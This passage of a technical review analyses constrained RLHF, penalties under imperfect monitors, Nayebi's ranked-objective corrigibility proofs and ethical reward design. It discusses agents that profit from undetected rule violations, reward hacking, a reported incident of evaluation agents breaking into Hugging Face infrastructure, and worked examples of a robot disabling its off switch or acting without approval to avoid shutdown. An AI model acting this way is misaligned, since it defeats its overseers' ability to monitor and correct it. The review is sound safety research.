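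This is one way to set the limit on optimisation that Marklund and colleagues proved must exist, but it still requires a measure closer to the true reward. If OpenAI had capped its thumbs-up reward in 2025 based on users' approval in the A/B test, it would probably have set the cap too high, for the same reason the test missed the flattery. Moskovitz and colleagues also give a method that avoids the preliminary runs by searching for the targets during a single training run, but the search can only be as good as the evaluation that guides it.

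### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept Dai and colleagues' formulation and tried to make it more reliable or less resource-intensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on it but criticises it for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. A sample average can meet the limit even when its upper confidence bound does not. If 1,000 sampled replies have an average harm score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 4, their average meets a limit of zero. But the standard error is about 0.13, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 0.11, which exceeds the limit. A designer who wanted to be 95 per cent sure would have to reject the model or collect more replies.

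There was also no proof that the training would reach the best policy within the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms with such a proof. Both alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, as Dai and colleagues did, but they work from human preferences without first fitting a reward model. They also allow for conversations of any length, while the original *Safe RLHF* covered only single exchanges. The number of updates and human comparisons they need grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the accuracy required.

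*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same constrained problem as a test case, with data and a reward model from the Peking University project. The designer sets a maximum for the multiplier, which has to be high enough. With a maximum of 1, the delivery robot would sprint forever, because Steady becomes the better policy only when the multiplier is above 1.2.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a limit on expected cost without retraining the model. In one version, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus the multiplier times the cost. Finding the right multiplier means searching over a single number, and the result is the exact solution to the problem with that limit. When the program instead steers the model token by token, the same multiplier is only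 a rule of thumb. Choosing among whole replies worked best of the methods that leave the model fixed, and came close to methods that fine-tune it.

### What an average limit allows

If constrained training succeeds, the average cost on the training prompts, as measured by the cost model, is within the limit. A model can meet this limit and still do a good deal of harm. If the limit is 0.1, for example, a model could give seriously harmful replies, with a cost of 5, to 1 per cent of prompts and replies with a cost of 0 to the rest. Its average cost would be 0.05, which is well within the limit.

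Negative costs leave even more room for harmful replies, because safe replies can offset them. Under the limit of −3 in Dai and colleagues' later rounds, a fifth of all replies could have a cost of 5 if the rest had a cost of −5. Their final model was much safer than that, but the limit alone didn't require it to be. A limit on a percentile, such as requiring 99.9 per cent of replies to have a cost of zero or less, would exclude both of these models. In 2017, Yinlam Chow and colleagues studied percentile constraints, and *Safe RLHF* cites their work.

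The average cost also depends on which prompts users send. If the prompts that draw harmful replies become ten times as common after release, the first model's average cost rises from 0.05 to 0.5, five times the limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

The cost model is also a proxy. In the third round, its classifications matched the workers' safety labels on 85.9 per cent of test replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticises it for reacting to keywords. A policy trained to lower its cost may learn to avoid alarming words but still give harmful replies. The 2.45 per cent figure is more reassuring than a low average cost would have been, because it came from people who read the replies.

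Somebody must also choose the limit and define harm. Dai and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to −3 after the first round, and treat it as a training setting. Their 14 categories of harm include "Controversial Topics, Politics", so a worker could mark a fair summary of an election dispute as unsafe. Another team might reasonably leave that category out, and the same limit would produce a different model. A model can also satisfy its limit and be of little use. For example, the baseline with an adjusted brevity weight met its limit but ended up guessing.

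### A fixed penalty for detected violations

*Safe RLHF* gives every reply a cost. When an agent carries out long tasks with software tools, developers may have only a monitor that notices some broken rules, and they can subtract a fixed penalty each time it does. Whether this deters violations is a matter of arithmetic. Let breaking a safety rule earn the agent 10 more than respecting it, and let the monitor detect one violation in five. With a penalty of 30, the average gain from a violation is

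$$10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 4,$$

so it still pays. At a penalty of 50 the agent breaks even, and only a penalty above 50 makes the violation a loss. In general, a violation with gain $g$, detection probability $p$ and penalty $L$ pays whenever $g > pL$. If detection merely cancels the gain, the agent still keeps 8 on average.

Baum (2026) bases an argument on this condition in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, a response to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum argues that if violations still increase reward after penalties, optimising reward can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what their authors intended. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even when nobody scores the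 reasoning. If an agent gets more reward in runs where it has convinced itself that a rule doesn't apply, training makes both that reasoning and the resulting action more common.

Economists would answer that the penalty is too small. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which a large enough sanction makes up for rare inspections. A person can pay only so much, but an AI developer decides how large the penalty is. Even if a monitor caught only one violation in a thousand, a penalty above 10,000 would, on average, outweigh a gain of 10. A penalty that doesn't deter every violation still does some good, because it stops training from reinforcing the behaviour that the monitor flags (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing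 It*).

If the monitor raises false alarms, very large penalties also reduce the reward for honest work. Suppose it flags one honest run in fifty. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the rates at which it flags violations and honest runs, which is 0.18, so the penalty has to exceed 55.6. Raising the penalty to 600 for a safety margin would reduce the reward for each honest run by 12 on average. An agent that earns less than 12 for honest work before penalties would then do better to refuse the task.

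The detection rate may also change. A penalty of 60 turns the gain of 10 into an average loss of 2 when the monitor catches one violation in five, but if the rate drops to one in ten, the same penalty leaves an average gain of 4. Baum warns that more training can lower the rate and so make an agent less safe. Hu and colleagues say that a monitor that is useful early in training may miss reward hacking later.

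A multiplier would save the designer from having to guess the figure of 50. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent of runs flagged and the monitor detects one violation in five. An agent that always broke the rule would have 20 per cent of its runs flagged, and the penalty would keep rising until violations no longer increased the agent's total reward. But the limit would still apply only to what the monitor flags. At this detection rate, 1 per cent of runs flagged means 5 per cent with violations, and at one in ten it means 10 per cent.

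Baum hedges the main conclusions, writing that optimisation "can favor" this attitude to rules and that alignment training "may be" an insufficient remedy, because an agent able to tell it apart from task training could learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Baum accepts that better monitors can help, but thinks that relying on them leads to a contest that developers might have to win every time.

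Hu and colleagues tried using a monitor's verdicts without a penalty. Their method, GRAFT, confines what a model learns from flagged runs to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, removing these parameters could prevent reward hacks, including some the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

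## Five ranked objectives meant to keep an agent correctable

An agent that is penalized for breaking a rule will still break it if the gain outweighs the penalty. A strict ranking rules out this tradeoff, because no gain on a lower objective makes up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives in this way, with the agent's ordinary task last, and proves theorems about when such an agent stays under human control.

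### The off-switch game

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it and shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when people ask it to.
- It does not stop them from pressing the shutdown button.
- It does not press the button itself or try to get it pressed.
- Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

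The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the problem to one decision. Nayebi uses a version in which the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. The agent may send a message, and then it disables the switch and acts, waits for approval, or turns itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for being off, and its supervisor turns it off three times in ten. Acting at once earns 1, while waiting earns 0.7 on average. A robot with no other reward will disable its off switch.

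### The case against a single reward stream

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi explained why earlier remedies fall short. A large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for blocking shutdown. An agent uncertain about what people want may manipulate the evidence, for example by drugging them so they report being satisfied. An agent made indifferent to shutdown may still create successors that resist it.

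Nayebi also proves that no single reward stream can meet all five conditions across a class of environments. In these, an agent earns nothing once it is shut down, and some disasters earn a positive reward. One tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward. An agent that maximises its total reward resists shutdown if it expects to earn something by staying on, and it tampers with its reward whenever it can.

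But Nayebi's own agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, which is a single number too. In the latest version of the paper, published in February 2026, Nayebi acknowledges combining the objectives linearly and argues that large enough gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result. The gaps do not remove the incentive to tamper, because an agent that looked far enough ahead would still gain from an action that replaced the whole sum with a larger constant. As with the pebble collector, the danger comes mainly from what the reward omits. Unlike the rewards in the impossibility proof, the weighted sum favours waiting and penalises irreversible moves.

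Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. There are older proofs about corrigible agents in other settings. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, added a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Forces in a hostile universe may be strong enough to break the layer.

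### What the five objectives measure

Each objective gives a score for one round of the game.

- Deference is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts at once or turns itself off.
- Switch access is 0 if the move leaves the chance of a working switch where it would have been had the agent done nothing. It falls towards −1 as the chance moves away from that level in either direction.
- Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true of the actual situation and its own observations, and −1 if anything is false.
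- Low impact compares the world after the move with the world after doing nothing, on a set of side measures such as whether the power supply still works. The average difference is the penalty, from 0 to −1. One side measure can be whether the agent's own objectives and weights are unchanged.
- Task reward is the ordinary reward for the job, between −$B$ and $B$.

Nayebi gives them weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$, in that order, and requires three gaps:

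$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The number $c_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero penalty for impact. If it is very close to zero, low impact must have a far larger weight than the task.

If $B$ is 1 and $c_{\min}$ is −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions, since 10 exceeds 9.5, 6 exceeds 3.5, and 5 exceeds 4. The proof compares the best total an agent could get with a given breach with the worst total it could get without it.

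| Breach | Best total with it | Worst total without it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting at once or turning itself off | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Lying while it waits | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Avoidable impact while waiting and honest | 14.5 | 15 | 0.5 |

In the top row, an agent that acts at once loses 10 for deference but might gain 6 for honesty and 1 for the task, for a total of −3. An agent that waits gains 10 for deference and at worst loses 6 for lying, 5 for impact and 1 for the task, for a total of −2. Waiting is still better by 1. Switch access needs no margin of its own, because waiting never disables the switch.

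Theorem 1 follows from these comparisons. Whatever the human does in the one-round game, every optimal agent waits, tells the truth, avoids any impact penalty and only then maximises its task reward. The fourth condition, about the agents it creates, does not arise in a single round.

The weighted sum agrees with the strict ranking on which policy is best, but it can order other policies differently. An agent that always waits and never lies but does its task as badly as possible scores 10 + 6 − 1 = 15. One that always waits, lies 1 per cent of the time and does its task perfectly scores 10 + 5.88 + 1 = 16.88, even though a strict ranking would put it below the first agent for lying. An agent that always waits, never lies and does its task perfectly beats both, but training may stop before finding it.

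### Allowing for small errors

Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error in the one-round game. The learned total may differ from the intended one by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and the agent's policy may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

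where the $\Delta$s are the three margins. For the example, the first factor is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If the second factor, the total error, is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 0.032.

Avoiding these failures does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives a case in which acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, gets permission and does harm. An optimal agent's expected task reward is at least 0 if shutdown is worth at least 0 on average and the human always turns the agent off when acting looks worse than shutdown.

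### An agent that barely looks ahead

Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds. The agent now maximises the discounted sum of its totals, and it may create other agents, which by assumption inherit its objectives. The theorem requires each of the three margins to satisfy

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which a correct choice now makes every later round as bad as possible.

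This condition puts a low ceiling on the discount factor. The margin for low impact is $\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $\alpha_4$ because $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1. The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are all larger than $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The margin is therefore less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$, and the condition can hold only if

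$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \frac14, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma < \frac19.$$

The margin for waiting lowers the ceiling on $\gamma$ further. Let $x = 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so every margin must exceed $xB_{\max}$. For waiting, this means $\alpha_1 > 1.5\alpha_4 + 0.5xB_{\max}$. Adding the other weights gives $B_{\max} > 4.5\alpha_4 + 0.5xB_{\max}$, and since $\alpha_4$ exceeds $xB_{\max}$, the right-hand side is more than $5xB_{\max}$. So $x$ is below 1/5 and $\gamma$ is below 1/11. With the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, $B_{\max}$ is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, which requires a discount factor below 1/117.

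Designers commonly use discount factors such as 0.99. With a discount factor of 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than a hundredth of the same reward now, so the theorem describes an agent that hardly plans ahead.

The appendix to the first version gives a higher limit. Nayebi states there that all three conditions can hold for discount factors below 1/3 when $c_{\min}$ is −1, and proposes clipping the reward for higher discount factors. The calculation raises $\alpha_4$ while holding the larger weights fixed, but $\alpha_4$ soon reaches $\alpha_3$, after which the larger weights must rise too. Clipping the task reward does not help, because the ceiling of 1/11 applies even when $B$ is close to 0. The February 2026 version states the theorem with the same condition on the margins.

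The guarantees are also weak within the permitted range. The bound on the probability of failure is proportional to the error, as Nayebi emphasises, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds because it contains the sum $1 + 1/\gamma + 1/\gamma^2 + \dots$, with one term per round. For the example weights and a discount factor of 0.005, guaranteeing a failure probability below 0.032 over three rounds would require a total error of about one ten-millionth.

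The theorem also covers a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. If the agent commits none of the three breaches, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and $T = 100$, this upper bound is 99.6 per cent.

The last part guarantees that the agent does at least as much good as immediate shutdown, provided the error stays below a limit. That limit is positive only if the lowest expected task reward in any safe situation is greater than $B$. But $B$ is the highest possible task reward, so the limit is never positive, and no agent with any error can meet the condition.

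### Whether looking ahead really matters

The ceiling of 1/11 comes from a worst case, and a better proof might avoid it. In a reply to a commenter under *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post summarising the work, Nayebi argues that the four safety objectives are local tests which the agent can pass in each round without predicting the future, and concludes that discounting does not affect them.

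That would be true of an agent that judged each round separately. The agent in Theorem 3 adds up its deference scores over time, which can give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the supervisor inspects the robot in one round, will turn it off if it waits then, and approves everything in later rounds. The paper defines deference as 0 when the agent makes none of its three moves, so a robot that is off presumably earns nothing for deference. If the robot acts without asking during the inspection, it loses at most 32 (20 for deference, 7 for switch access and 5 for impact). It can then go back to waiting and earn 10 a round for deference. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later rounds are worth 90, and differences in task reward could reduce the gain by at most 20. The robot therefore does better by acting without asking during the inspection, because it can then earn reward for deferring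 to people in later rounds.

One repair would be to give the agent full safety scores for every round after a shutdown. An agent that behaves well would then collect the highest possible safety total whether it was on or off, and a breach could gain only task reward. If a harmless move is always available, no breach pays as long as

$$|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 > \frac{2B\,\alpha_5}{1-\gamma}.$$

For any discount factor below 1, some choice of weights meets this condition. At a discount factor of 0.99, with $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, low impact must have more than 400 times the weight of the task. If $\alpha_4$ stays at 5, the task weight must be below 0.0125. Going from the lowest possible task reward to the highest then changes the total by less than 0.025, and an error of 0.0025 in the deference score has as much effect.

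### Five measures that must be right everywhere

The abstract refers to learning each objective to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems require a small error in every possible situation. Suppose the learned deference score is exact in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely situations, and in the last it gives +1 for disabling the switch when it should give −1. The mean-squared error is only 0.0004, but the worst error in the total is 20. Theorem 2 then gives an upper bound of 256 on the probability of failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An agent trained to maximise the learned total is also likely to seek out that situation.

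In the first version, Nayebi openly acknowledges this transfer of risk, describing the remaining problem as one of data and evaluation, where reward hacking depends on the quality of the measures. He also suggests a way to measure each objective in current language models. For deference, he proposes the probability of a token that ends the model's text, and for truthfulness, a fact-checker that looks up documents. Both measures could have a familiar fault, which is that they don't capture the intended objective. For example, a model may readily end its text but still, as an agent, run a command without waiting for approval. The latest version drops these suggestions, no longer calls the framework "implementable", and describes it as a guide to what researchers should learn to estimate.

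Even with exact measurement, the definitions could be wrong. For example, a robot may truthfully report that a corridor is clear but omit that the door at the end is locked. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so that objective has to include the appropriate side measures. The theorems also assume that nobody has altered the agent. For agents that attackers may have altered, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether they will ever misbehave.

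### Enforcing the ranking during training

An agent can follow a ranking of objectives without weights. In one family of algorithms from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns a separate estimate of the long-run total reward for each objective. In every state, it goes through the objectives in order of rank and, for each one, keeps only the remaining actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.

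Suppose the delivery robot meets a visitor and can brake, edge past or speed up. It expects these actions to lead to 0.10, 0.15 and 2 more close passes, and to 10, 12 and 13 more parcels. With a tolerance of 0.1, it rules out only speeding up, and it chooses to edge past because that delivers two more parcels than braking. With a tolerance of 0.01, it also rules out edging past, so it brakes.

The paper proves that this method converges to the right policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions. A designer usually can't know those gaps in advance. For a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the top objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. A tolerance of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 could therefore lead to as many as 10 extra discounted close passes,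 because the robot may give up a little safety in every state.

A second family of algorithms changes the policy directly. It improves a lower objective while Lagrange multipliers, like the one in *Safe RLHF*, hold the higher objectives close to the levels already reached. The designer does not need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable, as they would to set a fixed limit that the agent can meet. The paper compares both families with constrained methods in several environments and concludes that both families are practical. Neither guarantees safety during training, so the robot may have many close passes before it learns to avoid them.

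*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that danger by training only on recorded data. It alternates between a phase that reduces the cost of unsafe behaviour and a phase that raises the reward while a multiplier penalises cost above a set budget. Both phases keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. A version for several costs can rank collisions above traffic offences and both above passengers' comfort. On driving and robotics tasks from a standard benchmark, the researchers report fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods that also learn from recordings.

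LexiSafe limits cost but does not keep reducing it below the limit, because the reward phase accepts any policy within the budget. Its theorems also do not bound the final policy's cost. One bounds the cost of the policy after the safety phase, and another bounds how much reward the final policy loses. Yang, Liu and colleagues assume that the model keeps what it learned about safety, and use the multiplier to make this more likely. The data needed grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

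### Trivial gains and good-enough thresholds

A strict ranking can lead an agent to make absurd sacrifices for tiny gains in its top objective. If the delivery robot ranked safety first and could lower its yearly risk of hitting somebody from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion by never leaving its charging station, it would stay there. Two options almost never have exactly the same expected safety, so the lower objectives would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. The commenter on Nayebi's post objected that an agent which maximises expected values in strict order will in practice consider only the top one, unless it looks a short way ahead and can predict the outcome with certainty.

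Nayebi's scores partly avoid the problem because they produce exact ties. Every action in which the agent waits for approval scores +1 for deference, so the lower objectives can determine which of these actions it takes. The commenter accepted this but thought it would still be a challenge to build an actual AI that is short-sighted about its safety objectives in the right way.

The ranking still has the drawback that the agent must ask before everything it does. If a coding agent runs 1,000 commands and each needs five seconds of somebody's attention, approving them takes 83 minutes, even if every command is harmless. After a few hundred requests the person may stop reading them, but the guarantee of a good outcome depends on a human who turns the agent off when necessary. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that earlier work had not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive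 with the alternatives. It proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without a loss of performance.

The usual reply to the objection is to set a threshold. Once a higher objective reaches its threshold, further improvement no longer counts, and the agent turns to the next objective. With a threshold of 1 in a million a year, the robot could leave its charging station and deliver parcels. The February 2026 version of Nayebi's paper includes a threshold for low impact, so the agent is not penalized for effects below a level $\tau$. A designer could do the same for deference and require approval only for commands above a certain level of risk.

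A threshold is fixed, whereas the tolerance in lexicographic learning moves with the best available policy. Suppose the owners accept two close passes a day, but a trade fair fills the building and even the most careful policy now has ten. Every policy fails a threshold of two, so the robot concentrates on safety alone and may deliver almost nothing. With a tolerance of two, it may instead choose any policy with up to 12 close passes. The owners may not want that either, but they would have to notice for themselves that the limit had risen.

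Thresholds can also introduce errors. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals, using what it calls a lexicographic reward. A judge checks five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as length. According to the printed formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each of them and nothing for the secondary ones. Any other proposal earns one point for every criterion it meets. A proposal that meets all nine therefore earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria but meets everything else earns 7.

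After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 of the five primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. Most of that improvement lies below the point where the formula's reward drops, so these averages do not show whether the fault did any harm. Giving each primary criterion 5 points and each secondary criterion 1 point would remove the fault. The four secondary criteria together would then be worth less than one primary criterion, and a proposal that met all nine would earn 29 points, compared with 19 for the one that failed two primary criteria.

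## Choosing weights so that ethical behaviour is provably optimal

The number of criteria is enough to determine weights that enforce EvoIdeator's ranking. But for an agent that acts over many steps, a sufficient weight depends on what the agent can achieve in its environment. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues have developed ways to compute such a weight. In their approach, called ethical environment design, the designer changes the reward rather than the learning algorithm, so that an agent pursuing its own interest behaves ethically.

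### One moral value and three policies

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine an individual objective with one moral value. The moral reward has a negative part $R_N$ for breaking norms and a positive part $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy does as well as any policy can on both parts. Among the ethical policies, the designer wants one with the highest individual value. The agent trains on

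$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E),$$

where $R_0$ is the individual reward. The task is to find how large the ethical weight $w_e$ must be for every optimal policy to be one the designer wants.

Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents walk towards their goals and garbage blocks the path of one of them. This agent earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It earns 10 moral points for pushing the garbage into a wastebasket and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. With a discount factor of 0.7, three policies can be best, depending on the weight:

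| Policy | Individual value | Moral value | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The Unethical agent throws the garbage out of its way and arrives in four steps, while the Ethical agent uses the basket and takes six. The Regimented agent never throws garbage at the other agent. Its values match those of an agent that uses the basket in half its runs and arrives one step sooner in the rest.

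Ethical beats Regimented if $0.59 + 2.4w_e > 1.43 + 1.2w_e$, so the weight $w_e$ must exceed 0.84/1.2, or 0.7. It beats Unethical if $0.59 + 2.4w_e > 4.67 - 5w_e$, so the weight must exceed 4.08/7.4, or about 0.55. Any weight above 0.7 therefore meets both conditions.

The 2021 paper proves that after discarding every policy that is not best under any weight, which leaves the convex hull, the designer needs to compare only the two policies with the highest moral values. Suppose the designer skipped the first step and there were a fourth policy with values of 0.5 and 2.3. It would have the second-highest moral value, and because Ethical has higher values on both objectives, comparing those two would wrongly suggest that any positive weight is enough.

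The researchers set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent settled on the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) applied the same approach to a conversational agent that conducts surveys. That agent learned to ask its questions respectfully while still collecting information.

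### Several values in order of rank

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a value system, defined as a set of moral values and a ranking of them. The ranking includes the agent's own objective as the value of achievement, which may not come first. The ethical policy is the one that comes first in the lexicographic order.

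They prove that a weighted sum can always select this policy if there are finitely many states and actions. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, so any that fall short on the top value do so by at least some minimum amount. The possible gain on lower values is also limited, so a large enough weight on the top value makes the smallest shortfall outweigh the largest gain. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on lexicographic orders, which concerns the ranking of all policies, because here the weighted sum only has to rank the best policy first.

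The algorithm has three steps:

1. Convex Hull Value Iteration, an existing algorithm, computes the policies that are best under some set of positive weights, along with their values.
2. The program sorts these policies by the ranking of values and takes the first, $\pi^*$.
3. A linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds weights $w$ that make $\pi^*$ the best policy.

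For a single starting state, the linear programme is

$$\min_w \; w\cdot V^{\pi^*} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot V^{\pi^*} \ge w\cdot V^{\pi} + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other } \pi,$$

where $V^\pi$ lists the policy's value on each objective and $\epsilon$ is a small positive margin. All weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement is 1. The researchers minimise the total because they assume that incentives cost the designer something.

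They tested the method on a simulated car in a small grid of streets, with two pedestrians who move partly at random. The car gains 14 for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It also loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The method's first step found 14 policies. The ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and 0 on the other two values. The policy that is best for achievement alone scores 10 on it, but loses 20 on one of the other values and 7.5 on the other. With the computed weights, a Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy.

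Those weights were 1, 0.75 and 0.55, and the largest belongs to achievement, the lowest-ranked value, so the weights don't measure how important the values are. They depend on the size of the rewards and on what the car can gain in these streets by hitting someone. They also aren't necessarily the smallest that work, because the ethical policy scores 0 on safety and comfort, and the total the programme minimises is therefore 6 whatever weights those two values have.

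A journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

To measure the cost of computation, the 2023 study used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each objective. These are the average times for grids seven cells wide:

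| Objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but adding the last one multiplied the running time by 25. Nearly all the running time goes into the first step, and the other two steps take a few thousandths of a second. Of the 64 combinations of width and number of objectives, 13 took more than ten hours.

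### What the guarantee takes as given

Every policy that maximises the weighted sum is guaranteed to be ethical as the designer has defined it. This guarantee depends on the decision process being finite and having the stated rewards and transition probabilities.

The value rewards must be correct, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume that they are already available. *ME*, a paper on modelling ethical values, examines the difficulties of setting such rewards by hand, which it describes as common practice. In the Public Civility Game, for example, littering on empty ground carries no penalty. If a town considers littering wrong even there, the reward omits that norm, and the proof will not reveal the omission.

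The single-value version also requires that some policy is best on both norms and praiseworthy acts. If a robot can help someone who has fallen only by entering a room that is off limits, no policy is best on both, and the guarantee does not apply. Because the two have the same weight, a reward of 10 for helping would outweigh a penalty of 5 for entering, whether or not the designer wanted that. The version with several values avoids this because some policy always comes first in a ranking.

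The model of the environment must also be accurate. Suppose the Unethical agent actually hits the other one less often than the model predicts, so that its moral value is −2 instead of −5. With the weight of 0.71, it scores 4.67 − 1.42 = 3.25, against 2.29 for Ethical. The agent would learn to throw the garbage, although the weight was provably sufficient in the model. The designer would have needed a weight above 0.93.

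Finally, the agent must learn an optimal policy. At a weight of 0.71, the Ethical policy scores 2.294 and the Regimented policy 2.282, so an agent that scores about half a per cent below the best may have learned the Regimented policy. A weight of 1 would widen the gap from 0.012 to 0.36. Choosing the smallest sufficient weight keeps the incentive small but leaves almost no room for imperfect learning.

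### Larger environments and neural networks

The proof that a sufficient weight exists relies on a smallest shortfall, and an environment with continuous actions may not have one. Suppose a robot can choose any speed $x$ from 0 to 1, with an individual value of $x$ and a moral value of $-x^2$ for the risk to others. Only standing still is ethical. But for any weight $w_e$ of at least 0.5, the weighted sum $x - w_e x^2$ is highest at $x = 1/(2w_e)$, so a weight of 50 still gives a speed of 0.01, and no finite weight gives zero. A large finite environment has a smallest shortfall, but it may be so small that the necessary weight is very large.

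The convex hull is also impractical to compute in large environments, where designers usually train neural networks. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, converges to an optimum under known conditions, but a neural network may settle on a policy that is good without being optimal. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it does not apply to such a network.

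In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group acknowledge that their earlier guarantees rest on strict assumptions that severely limit the size of the environment. They replace the exact computation with repeated training. They first use a lexicographic algorithm with neural networks to learn a reference policy that prioritises the moral objective. They then choose a weight, train agents on the weighted sum, and check whether the agents' moral return is close to the reference policy's. If it is, they try a smaller weight, and if not, a larger one, halving the range of candidate weights each time.

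They applied this to a game with more than $10^{64}$ states, in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85 per cent of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient ones in 15 per cent. An agent with enough apples can donate to a shared box, which reduces its own reward by 1 and earns it 0.7 moral points. Donating therefore increases its total reward only if the weight on moral points exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. After seven training runs for each group, the search produced a weight of 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and 1.72 for a group with four.

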